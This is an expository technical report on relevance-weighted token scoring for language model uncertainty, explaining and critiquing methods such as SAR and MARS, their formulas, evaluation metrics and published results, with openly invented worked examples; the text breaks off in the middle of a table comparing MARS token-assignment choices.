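# Relevance-weighted token scoring for language model uncertainty

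## Token probabilities and why some tokens should count for more

A large language model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a number to help readers identify answers that are probably wrong. One way to get this number with little extra computation is to use the probabilities the model already computes for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Relevance-weighted token scoring combines these probabilities into one score, giving more weight to the tokens that state the answer ("Mars") than to the tokens around them ("It would be").

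Researchers developed the idea on open models from 2023 and 2024. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proposed a version called SAR in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, and Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) followed in *MARS* with one that takes the question into account. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) still lists SAR's token score among the token-level measures for models that read images as well as text.

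### From probabilities to a score for one answer

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each new token, the model processes the question and everything it has written so far, then computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to 1. The program then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

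The model gives the $i$-th token of its answer a probability $p_i$, and the surprisal of that token is $-\ln p_i$. Less likely tokens have higher surprisal. It is 0.05 for a probability of 0.95, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. The product of all the $p_i$ is the sequence probability, the chance that the model produces exactly this string of tokens. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of the whole answer is the sum of its token surprisals.

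That sum penalises length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a sequence probability of 0.35; forty such tokens have 0.015, though the model was no less sure at any step. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore divided by length in their work on translation and speech recognition. The length-normalised score is the average surprisal per token,

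$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p_i,$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. The same quantity in another form is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.9 for both strings above.

Dividing by length became standard practice, but Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) wrote in *Semantic Uncertainty* that it had "little theoretical justification" and that it assumes the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on the answer's length. That is sometimes roughly true, but longer answers can be more uncertain, for instance when the correct answer is a word or two and the model rambles. In the paper's experiments, length normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, where questions are about a supplied paragraph and answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where answers to trivia questions are very short.

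Surprisal depends only on the probability of the token that the model wrote. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) treats this as a weakness, since it leaves out the probabilities of the other candidates. Entropy, the average surprisal over all candidate tokens, includes them, but it can be worse at detecting errors. Malinin and Gales compared the two on English-to-German translation, using an error-detection scale on which 0 is uninformative and 100 is perfect. The surprisal of the written tokens scored 45.8 and entropy scored 28.1. Their explanation is that entropy measures how likely an error is at a given position, while surprisal measures how likely the written token is to be an error. In translation many continuations are acceptable, so the unused candidates mostly add noise.

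### Entropy over several answers

Everything so far needs a single answer. A costlier approach draws several answers to the same question and looks at how they spread. Predictive entropy is the average surprisal of whole answers. In practice researchers estimate it from $B$ sampled answers $s_1,\dots,s_B$ to a question $x$:

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln P(s_b\mid x).$$

The term "Predictive Entropy" can confuse anyone comparing papers. Duan and colleagues use it for the summed surprisal of one answer, which they then average over several answers. In this report, it always means the quantity computed over several sampled answers.

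Two sampled answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, and entropy computed over the answers counts them separately. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now puts 0.9 on one meaning. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing and takes the entropy over the resulting groups, which gives 0.33 in the second case. Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers using an entailment model, a small model that classifies whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral to another. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. With OPT, an open model of 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy predicted correctness better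 than predictive entropy on both datasets.

Grouping answers solves only part of the phrasing problem. The probability of each sampled answer is still a product over all its tokens, including "It's", and Kuhn and colleagues concede that semantic entropy will give too much weight to tokens that are not keywords. Relevance weighting tries to correct this. It also works on a single answer, so *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as a single-generation method, although the model must finish the answer before it can be scored.

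### The weighted score

Nearly all the fixed formulas in this field are cases of one expression:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i\,(-\ln p_i).$$

Here $w_i$ is the relevance weight of token $i$. Setting every weight to $1/L$ gives the length-normalised score, and setting every weight to 1 gives the surprisal of the whole sequence. Setting the weight to 1 for the most surprising token and 0 for the rest gives the maximum token surprisal, another common choice. Hard selection ignores some tokens by setting their weights to 0. Bakman and colleagues write the rule as a product, $\prod_i p_i^{w_i}$. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum above, so the two forms rank answers identically. Either form can replace the ordinary answer probability in predictive or semantic entropy.

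The example below uses made-up probabilities and weights to show the effect that weighting can have. Suppose a model correctly replies "It would be Mars" when asked which planet people call the Red Planet, and wrongly replies "The answer is Venus" when asked which planet is closest to the Sun.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Weight | Weight × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
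| would | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| be | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mars | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| **Right answer** | | **average 0.57** | | **sum 0.26** |
| The | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Venus | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| **Wrong answer** | | **average 0.27** | | **sum 0.66** |

With equal weights, the correct answer, Mars, has an uncertainty of 0.57 and the wrong answer, Venus, has 0.27, so anyone relying on the score would trust the wrong answer more. In the Mars answer, the model's uncertainty was high for the opening words and low for the planet's name. In the Venus answer, it was the reverse. Putting 0.7 of the weight on the planet's name changes the uncertainties to 0.26 for Mars and 0.66 for Venus, so the correct answer now has the lower score.

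The example was constructed to show this effect, but there are reasons to think that many real answers behave the same way. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) notes that a correct token can have low probability because several continuations are equally correct or because the token is rare in the training data. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also includes experiments on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, provides more direct evidence. For between 59% and 67% of TriviaQA questions, the sampled answers included different wordings of the same meaning. In a case study, the amount of variation in wording once the meaning was fixed correlated only weakly with correctness. Wording may still carry some information about correctness, though. "It would be" might be a hedge, and a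 weighting that discounts it would lose that information.

### How researchers test a score

A model's uncertainty has no known true value to compare the score with, so researchers test how well the score predicts something they can check. This is nearly always whether the answer is correct; Liang and colleagues found that 146 of 159 surveyed papers used this target. However, papers define correctness differently. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by Rouge-L, exceeded 0.3, whereas Duan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. An answer with an overlap of 0.4 would count as correct under the first threshold but not the second, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

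The most common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three right answers score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.9, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them (all but 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

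The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is closer to how someone might use the score. Reject the most uncertain answer, then the next, and track the accuracy of those that remain. Then compare the area under that curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that rejects every wrong answer first. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on agents that defer when uncertain, gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}},$$

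where each $A$ is an area. For the five answers above, accuracy starts at 0.60, rises to 0.75 after one rejection and drops to 0.67 after two, because the second answer to go is a right one. The oracle would have reached 1.00 by then, and random rejection stays at 0.60 on average. Using the mean over these three steps as a simple stand-in for the area gives a PRR of 0.39.

The toy calculation stops after rejecting two of five answers, in line with a common convention. *ReDAct* computes the curve only up to 50% rejection, so that extreme rejection cannot inflate the figure, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) does the same on the grounds that discarding more than half of all answers is rarely practical. Continuing the toy calculation until one answer is left changes the PRR to 0.75 for the same scores. PRR is zero or below when a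 score does no better than chance. Unlike AUROC, it also works when quality comes in degrees, as in translation. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers PRR because its normalisation makes it robust when the numbers of right and wrong answers are very unequal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 for ten answers and gets seven right, and states 0.6 for another ten and gets five right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15.

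Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration, or the reverse, because AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the confidences, while ECE depends on their values. Twelve of those twenty answers are right. If every answer gets a confidence of 0.6, the ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because a constant score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Liang and colleagues make the same point about constant scores. If the original confidences are instead halved to 0.45 and 0.3, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the ECE rises to 0.225.

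A weighted surprisal can be any number from zero upwards. Converting it to a probability-like figure gives 0.77 for the Mars answer, but nothing guarantees that 77% of answers with that figure are right. With enough labelled answers, a developer can correct these figures by fitting a curve that maps scores to success rates. A curve that always rises cannot change how the answers are ranked, so the ranking depends on the score itself. Kuhn and colleagues also preferred AUROC for free text because a language model assigns probabilities to strings, and a fair test of calibration would need the total probability of every phrasing of the right answer, which nobody can compute. Of the 146 papers that target correctness, 81 report only ranking, so their results don't show whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

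### Where the weights come from, and what they cannot mend

The weights in the Mars example were arbitrary, but a real method needs a definition of relevance. A token may be relevant because removing it changes the answer's meaning, because it responds to the question, or because later tokens depend on it. The same token can be relevant under one definition and irrelevant under another. The paper on code revision uses the third definition, since an early mistake in a program can spread through everything after it.

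Relevance-weighted scoring needs a way to estimate relevance for each new answer. It can use a small model to compare sentences, use the language model's own attention pattern, or prompt the language model to list the answer's keywords. Each method adds computation and introduces its own errors.

A method must also specify how to combine weights and probabilities. The weights may sum to 1, mix relevance with the plain $1/L$, or switch tokens on and off. LARS, a later method, replaces the fixed formula with a scoring function learned from labelled answers. Published methods often differ in their definition of relevance, judge and formula all at once, so a better result does not by itself show which choice was responsible.

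Weighting cannot correct the score when the model is confidently wrong on the key token. If the weights are not negative and sum to 1, the score is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the highest surprisal in the answer. If the probability of "Venus" in the example rose from 0.40 to 0.95, the most surprising token in the wrong answer would be "The", at 0.11. Every possible weighting would then score that answer at most 0.11, and the correct answer about Mars, at 0.26, would look more doubtful. Weighting can also overstate uncertainty. Asked who wrote *Tom Sawyer*, a model might split its probability between "Mark" and "Samuel", since Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. Extra weight on the name would then raise the score, even though the uncertainty is only about wording. Semantic entropy can help there if the entailment model treats the two names as equivalent.

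Confident errors are not unusual. Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to models trained to translate English into German, and the models often copied the French into the output with high probability. Uncertainty was lower for the French sentences than for ordinary English ones. The sequence-based score had an AUROC of about 0.2 for detecting foreign input, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

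Other parts of the model may still contain some trace of such errors. Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct, some using only features of the token probabilities and others also using the model's hidden state (its internal activations). On TriviaQA, adding the hidden state raised the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.908 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 0.894 to 0.899 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It helped most on confident errors. The gains are modest, and they require labelled data and access to the model's internals, whereas a weighted score needs only the token probabilities and a way to judge relevance.

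## Relevance measured by deleting each token

Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) tests whether each token in an answer matters by deleting it and checking whether the meaning changes. Duan and colleagues released the method in 2023 and published it at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2024. The "attention" in the name is figurative and means that the score should concentrate on the tokens that matter. SAR does not use the attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, which controls how much each token draws on earlier ones.

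### From a deletion to a score

Duan and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "density of an object" when asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume. Only "density" really answers the question. To detect this automatically, the method takes the question followed by the full answer, and the question followed by the answer with one token missing. A sentence-similarity model reads both texts and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how close they are in meaning. One minus that number is the token's raw relevance. For a question $x$, an answer $s$ and a similarity model $g$,

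$$r_i = 1-\left|g(x\cup s,\; x\cup s\setminus\{z_i\})\right|,$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th token. Dividing each raw relevance by the sum over the answer gives the relevance weights:

$$w_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_n r_n}.$$

The token-level score, TokenSAR, multiplies each token's surprisal by its weight and adds up the results. Because the weights sum to 1, a long answer does not get a higher score just for being long. The similarity model in the main experiments was a version of RoBERTa-large, which is far smaller than the language models being evaluated.

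With invented similarities and probabilities, the density answer works out like this:

| Token | Similarity after deletion | Raw relevance | Weight | Probability | Surprisal | Weight × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| of | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| an | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| object | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
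| **Whole answer** | | **0.50** | **1.00** | | **average 0.78** | **sum 0.40** |

The word "of" accounts for 74% of the total surprisal but only 23% of the weighted score. Its low probability in the table is modeled on an example that Duan and colleagues use to motivate the method, in which "of" has an extremely high surprisal and makes the plain score misleading.

Deleting the only token in a one-token answer leaves no answer text to compare with the original. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty scores, gives such an answer a fixed similarity of 0.5 (*Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.cross_encoder_similarity*). This value doesn't affect the score, because a lone token always gets a weight of 1. TokenSAR therefore gives one-token answers the same score as plain surprisal. Duan and colleagues found that SAR mainly changed the ranking of medium-length and long answers.

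The library also differs from the original experiments in which answers it uses to compute uncertainty. Duan and colleagues graded the answer a model gives when it always takes the most probable token, but they computed the uncertainty from five or ten other answers drawn at random. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.token_sar* applies the formula to the most-probable-token answer, which takes less computation and makes TokenSAR a single-answer score. The two set-ups may give different results.

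### Which tokens carry the uncertainty

As the first step in their case for SAR, Duan and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter OPT model to generate ten answers to each CoQA question. They computed each token's relevance and its share of the answer's total surprisal, then sorted the tokens into ten bands of relevance and added up the shares within each band. Most tokens had low relevance, and the low-relevance bands accounted for far more of the uncertainty than the high-relevance ones.

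A band's sum depends on how many tokens it contains. If an answer has nine filler tokens, each with a surprisal of 0.2, and one key token with a surprisal of 1, the filler accounts for 64% of the total, although the key token is five times as uncertain as any filler token. Duan and colleagues chose sums because averages would hide the combined effect of many irrelevant tokens. That is reasonable if the concern is a score that adds up all tokens equally. But the chart doesn't show that a typical irrelevant token is more uncertain than a typical relevant one, and other evidence suggests that it usually isn't.

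*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) measured the layer at which a model's final prediction becomes its top candidate. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happened on average at around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. *Information from coincidences* (2026) compared the predictions that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, made from different stretches of context. The predictions agreed most on function words and punctuation and least on content words, though this comes from a single run of 40 tokens. Both results suggest that function words are easier to predict.

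In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed a far larger sample of 660,480 responses by five reasoning models to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They sorted the tokens by the characters in them and averaged the model's certainty for each type. One of their four measures is the log probability of the most likely token at each position. With the sign reversed, so that higher values mean less certainty, as with surprisal, it averaged 0.26 for word tokens, 0.11 for punctuation and formatting, 0.08 for mathematical symbols and 0.02 for digits. Words had the lowest certainty on every measure, in every combination of model and dataset.

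The premise of SAR is wrong for punctuation if it is read as a claim about individual tokens. A comma carries little meaning, but the model usually assigns it a high probability. The finding doesn't settle whether the premise holds for function words such as "of" and "the", because Zhou and colleagues' word category includes any string of letters. Digits are awkward for a different reason, since they are often the answer to a mathematics problem yet are the most certain tokens of all.

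Equal weights are still a poor choice. Even if filler tokens are mostly predictable, they can dilute an average, because many near-certain tokens pull it down and hide the model's uncertainty about the one word that matters. An occasional surprising "of" raises the score and makes a good answer look uncertain. Relevance weights address both problems, but dilution only affects scores that divide by length, since adding a token with a surprisal of 0.02 to an undivided sum hardly changes it.

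Zhou and colleagues also tried giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits a quarter of the weight each, regardless of how many of each a response contained. For four of the five models, this made it easier to tell correct from incorrect responses to the same question, raising AUROC by 0.009 to 0.023. For the fifth, AUROC fell by 0.008. Dropping digits and a small leftover category raised AUROC by 0.005 to 0.008 on average, but helped in only eight or nine of 15 combinations of model and dataset. These results don't test SAR, because the weights depend on a token's characters rather than its meaning. They do suggest that the mix of token types slightly distorts a response's average, and that removing whole types is not a good way to correct it.

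### Agreement between sampled answers

The full SAR score has a further component, SentSAR, which does not weight tokens at all. It takes several sampled answers and lowers the uncertainty of those that resemble the others. For the $j$-th answer,

$$E_j=-\ln\Big(P(s_j\mid x)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\neq j} g(s_j,s_k)\,P(s_k\mid x)\Big),$$

and SentSAR is the average of $E_j$ over the samples. Duan and colleagues set the constant $t$, which they call a temperature, to 0.001. That multiplies the agreement with other answers by 1,000, so an answer's own probability hardly counts unless almost nothing else resembles it.

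SentSAR is therefore largely a measure of consistency, like semantic entropy, but it uses degrees of similarity instead of an entailment model's yes-or-no decisions. Duan and colleagues preferred degrees because they checked the entailment model by hand on 120 questions with long answers and found about 36.7% of its decisions undesirable. The exact temperature matters little. With OPT-13b on CoQA, full SAR scored an AUROC of 0.753 at a temperature of 0.001 and 0.752 at a temperature of 1, where nine other answers can still easily outweigh one. At a temperature of 10, it scored 0.743.

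Full SAR combines the two components by replacing every sequence probability in the SentSAR formula with $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}}$. A good result for full SAR can therefore come from agreement between samples, the token weights, or both.

### How much the token weights added

Duan and colleagues tested the components separately on two groups of models. The chat models were Vicuna-13b, Vicuna-33b, WizardLM-13b and LLaMA-2-13b-chat, answering questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. The base models, which had no training to follow instructions, were four sizes of OPT and two of LLaMA on CoQA, plus the two LLaMA models on TriviaQA. These are the average AUROCs:

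| Score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 0.644 | 0.712 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| Unnormalised predictive entropy | 0.675 | 0.643 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| SentSAR | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| Full SAR | 0.724 | 0.742 |

The threshold for a correct answer differs between columns (a Rouge-L overlap of 0.5 for the chat models and 0.3 for the base models), so scores are comparable only within a column.

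The paper's headline result is that full SAR beat semantic entropy by 0.071 on the chat models, but the token weights contributed almost nothing to that gain. SentSAR alone scored 0.727, and adding the token weights to make full SAR lowered this to 0.724. The weights raised the score slightly for three of the four models on TriviaQA and lowered it for all four on SciQ. TokenSAR by itself scored 0.678, against 0.675 for unnormalised predictive entropy. It was ahead in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, level in two and behind in one.

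TokenSAR's weights sum to 1, so the length-normalised score is arguably a better baseline. Against that score the gain is a respectable 0.034, and relevance weights did beat equal weights on the chat models. But summing without dividing by length does almost as well, and it needs no similarity model or deletions. Dilution would explain this if chat models surround their answers with varying amounts of predictable text, which would distort an average but have little effect on a sum. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it on these data.

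For the base models, the length-normalised score is instead the better baseline, at 0.712 against 0.643 without normalisation. TokenSAR's lead over it is again only 0.003. On average, TokenSAR therefore scored slightly higher than the better plain score in each group. This has some practical value because a user often can't tell in advance whether to divide by length, but the lead is much smaller than the headline gain suggests, and later re-tests do not always find it.

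On the base models, SentSAR scored 0.696 and full SAR, which adds TokenSAR, scored 0.742, but most of that 0.046 gain may well come from length correction rather than relevance weighting. Replacing the sequence probability with $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}}$ introduces both, and length correction alone improved plain predictive entropy by 0.069 on the same models. A SentSAR with ordinary length-normalised probabilities would separate the two effects, but Duan and colleagues' tables don't include one. With LLaMA-13b on TriviaQA, adding TokenSAR lowered the score from 0.749 to 0.716.

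The choice of similarity model mattered more than TokenSAR's 0.003. For OPT models of four sizes, full SAR scored between 0.735 and 0.753 with RoBERTa as the similarity model. Switching to MiniLM or MPNet, two other off-the-shelf models, lowered the score by roughly 0.01. Using OPT-13b itself to compare the texts lowered it by 0.014 to 0.020, probably because OPT-13b wasn't trained for that task. Every version still beat semantic entropy, which scored between 0.699 and 0.726. Full SAR uses the similarity model both for deleting tokens and for comparing answers, so the experiment can't show which of these depends on a good similarity model.

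The medical results have the same limitation, because they cover only full SAR. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, SAR scored 0.717 with Vicuna-13b against 0.685 for semantic entropy, and 0.702 against 0.655 with LLaMA-2-13b-chat. On MedQA, which draws on professional board exams, the differences between SAR and semantic entropy were −0.001, 0.007 and 0.015 across the three models, and neither method scored above 0.635. An AUROC of 0.635 means that a wrong answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a right one more than a third of the time, which is too weak to rely on in medicine. Semantic entropy is also a weak baseline here, as unnormalised predictive entropy beat it on the other chat-model tests but is missing from the medical comparison.

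### Where deletion goes wrong

Deleting a token that is only part of a word leaves a fragment. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, object that such non-words could confuse the similarity model. This seems right, but they do not mention a further problem. Zhou and colleagues found that a model is much more confident in the later pieces of a word than in the first. For example, "us" is easy to predict after "Ven". In two-piece words, the top candidate's average surprisal was 0.22 for the first piece and 0.02 for the second.

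Deletion can still give both pieces of a split word a high relevance. Suppose "Venus" is a single token with a weight of 0.7 and a surprisal of 0.92, so it contributes 0.64 to the score. If it is split into two pieces with a weight of 0.35 each and surprisals of 0.92 and 0.02, the contribution drops to 0.33, and the answer looks about half as doubtful because of how the tokeniser split the word. Deleting whole words would avoid both problems, and *Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on medical questions that shares two authors with SAR, works with words. The practical effect is uncertain. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the first piece of each split word, correct and incorrect responses became easier to tell apart in just six to eight of 15 combinations. However, their responses were thousands of tokens long, and a single split name could matter more in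 a five-word answer.

Lin and colleagues also object to the amount of computation. TokenSAR needs one comparison per token, and each comparison covers the whole answer, so the amount of text the similarity model must process grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. For five sampled answers of 20 tokens each, full SAR needs 100 comparisons for the deletions and ten more for the pairs of answers. Duan and colleagues published timings for SentSAR but not for the deletions. Comparing five answers with each other took 2.58 seconds per question, on top of 5.28 seconds to generate them and compute their probabilities. The deletions do not depend on one another, so a program can run them in batches (LM-Polygraph does ten at a time). The computation is manageable for answers of a few words but would be hard to justify for a page of text.

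Repetition causes a different kind of error. If a model replies "It's Paris. The capital is Paris", deleting either "Paris" leaves the other in place, so the meaning hardly changes and both get a low relevance. Normalisation then shifts their weight to the remaining words. A synonym has the same effect, as does a question that already contains the answer. If a model is asked whether Mars or Venus is closer to the Sun and replies "Venus is closer", deleting "Venus" from the reply still leaves it in the question. Deletion measures how much the text loses, so a redundant token can get a low relevance even when it is the most important one in the answer. These errors follow from the formula, but Duan and colleagues do not examine how often they occur in real answers.

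TokenSAR, as Duan and colleagues define it, compares the question and answer with and without each token, and LM-Polygraph does the same. Lin and colleagues call TokenSAR "context-unaware", which is a mistaken description of that formula. Their own TokenSAR baseline left out the question and compared only the answer with and without the token. Their criticism and their results, in which TokenSAR sometimes did worse than the better of the two plain scores, apply better to that version than to the original.

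Still, they are right that the comparison can give high relevance to a detail the answer doesn't need. One of their examples is the question "What did Neil Armstrong do on July 20, 1969?", with an answer that repeats the date and adds that Armstrong landed on the Moon with Buzz Aldrin. Deleting part of the date should change little, because the question still contains it, so here the original method does use context. Deleting part of Aldrin's name removes a fact that appears nowhere else, so the similarity model will give the name a high relevance, though the question was about Armstrong and the answer would be just as correct without it.

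Including the question in both texts does not lower Aldrin's weight, because the similarity model only judges whether the texts mean the same. To give Aldrin a low weight, a method has to judge whether each part of the answer responds to the question. Long prompts add another problem. When both texts include a whole paragraph, as they can in CoQA, one missing token is a tiny part of the text, and the weights may depend on differences in similarity too small to mean much. Masking whole phrases makes these differences larger.

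## Relevance measured against the question

Meaning-Aware Response Scoring (MARS), which Bakman and colleagues presented at the 2024 Association for Computational Linguistics conference, tests whether a reply still answers the question when part of it is removed. Unlike TokenSAR, it removes whole phrases and uses a model that scores answers to questions instead of one that compares sentences.

### Grading an answer with a phrase missing

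The judge is BERT matching (BEM), which Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. Researchers were scoring question-answering systems by word overlap with a reference answer, which can reject a good paraphrase and accept a wrong answer that shares most of the reference's words. BEM takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means the candidate could replace the reference. It was trained on 9,090 human-rated pairs of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, and it agreed with the raters on about 90% of new pairs.

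The raters accepted a candidate if it kept everything relevant to the question and added nothing misleading or superfluous. A candidate could therefore omit irrelevant details and still pass.

This rule suits deletion well. MARS uses the language model's full answer as the reference and the same answer without one phrase as the candidate, so it doesn't need the correct answer. BEM should accept the Neil Armstrong answer without Buzz Aldrin's name, which gives the name low relevance. It should reject "is closer" as a reply to the question about Mars or Venus, which gives "Venus" high relevance. TokenSAR can get both cases wrong. Repetition is still a problem, as in the answer that names Paris twice.

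It is less clear how much BEM relies on the question. On one question-answering system's answers, its judgments matched the raters' 90.7% of the time when its input included the question and 89.3% of the time when its input was only the two answers. Presumably most pairs in the data are easy to judge without the question. A symmetric version of BEM matched the raters on 84.6% of the test pairs, against 89.7% for the original, so the direction of the comparison seems to matter more.

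BEM was also trained on short extracts such as a name or a date, while MARS applies it to sentences with words removed. Bulian and colleagues caution that their approach does not apply directly to long answers. They also found that BEM tends to accept answers with extra, possibly false, details, but this matters less for MARS, which only removes words.

### From a grade to a weight

If BEM returns $o_k$ for the answer without phrase $k$, the raw relevance of that phrase is $r_k = 1-o_k$. A softmax with a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01 turns the raw relevances into shares that sum to 1:

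$$v_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

Each token then gets an equal part of its phrase's share. If phrase $k$ has $n_k$ tokens, each of them gets $u_i = v_k/n_k$, and its final relevance weight in an answer of $L$ tokens is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{2L}+\frac{u_i}{2}.$$

The low temperature makes the softmax give nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring phrase. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies every difference in score by 100 before the exponential, so a difference of 0.1 between two phrases makes the ratio of their weights $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. A difference of 0.05 makes it 148 to 1. In sample outputs that Bakman and colleagues published, "Mars" gets a share of 0.956 in "It is Mars", and "Tokyo" gets 0.994 in "Tokyo is the capital city of Japan".

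With TokenSAR's plain division, 0.4 and 0.3 would give a ratio of only 4 to 3. The two rules also differ when no deletion changes BEM's output much. Raw relevances of 0.002 and 0.001 give a ratio of 2 to 1 under TokenSAR's rule and 1.1 to 1 under the softmax. MARS therefore weights the phrases almost equally in such cases, which seems safer when the differences may be noise.

The term $1/(2L)$ spreads the other half of the weight evenly over all tokens. A MARS score is thus the average of the length-normalised score and a relevance-weighted score:

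$$U=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_i(-\ln p_i)+\sum_i u_i(-\ln p_i)\right].$$

In the earlier example about Mars and Venus, if the values of $u$ are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the first three tokens have a final weight of 0.175 each and the planet has 0.475. The correct answer, "It would be Mars", then gets an uncertainty of 0.41, and the wrong answer, "The answer is Venus", gets 0.47. The wrong answer still scores higher, but the gap is much narrower than with relevance alone, which gives 0.26 and 0.66. MARS would usually spread $u$ less evenly than this. With all of $u$ on the planet, the scores are 0.31 and 0.59.

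Because half the weight is spread evenly, the real answer keeps some weight even if BEM puts nearly all of $u$ on the wrong phrase. However, surprising filler also keeps half the influence it had under equal weights. Bakman and colleagues published no comparison with other mixtures or temperatures, so it is hard to tell whether an even mixture and a temperature of 0.01 are good choices.

MARS changes nothing when the answer is a single phrase, such as "William Shakespeare". The phrase gets all of $u$, its tokens share it equally, and every final weight is $1/L$. MARS can only help when the answer contains something besides the key phrase. It also works poorly for questions that ask for two things. If someone asks when and where a person was born, and the date has a raw relevance of 0.8 and the place 0.7, almost all of $u$ goes to the date.

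Bakman and colleagues compare MARS with TokenSAR on an ornate, 38-token answer to a question about the world's tallest building. TokenSAR gives the six tokens of "The Burj Khalifa" 15% of the total weight, slightly less than the 16% they would get from equal weights, and gives 19% to "modern engineering and architecture". MARS assigns the building's name 84% of $u$, which becomes half of the final weight when averaged with equal weights. The inventors of MARS chose this single example, but it does show that removing a phrase can lose information without losing the answer to the question.

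### Why phrases instead of tokens

Deleting tokens one at a time from "Hamlet is written by William Shakespeare" gives "William" little weight because the answer is still right without it, even though the first name is part of the answer. MARS instead uses Flair, an off-the-shelf language tool, to split the answer into phrases, such as noun and verb phrases, and then removes each phrase as a whole.

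In the experiment that tested phrases, masking them instead of single tokens accounted for about half of the improvement over length-normalised scoring. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, the length-normalised score of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.702. Masking tokens one by one with BEM raised it to 0.725, and masking phrases raised it to 0.751. For Mistral-7B, the three figures were 0.726, 0.753 and 0.780. When the scores were used to compute semantic entropy, masking phrases added less than 0.01 over masking tokens for either model.

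The method still has to divide a phrase's share among its tokens. If a tokeniser splits "Shakespeare" into "Shake" and "speare", equal sharing has the same problem as TokenSAR with a split "Venus". Bakman and colleagues therefore tried giving the whole share to one token:

| Which token gets the phrase's share | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
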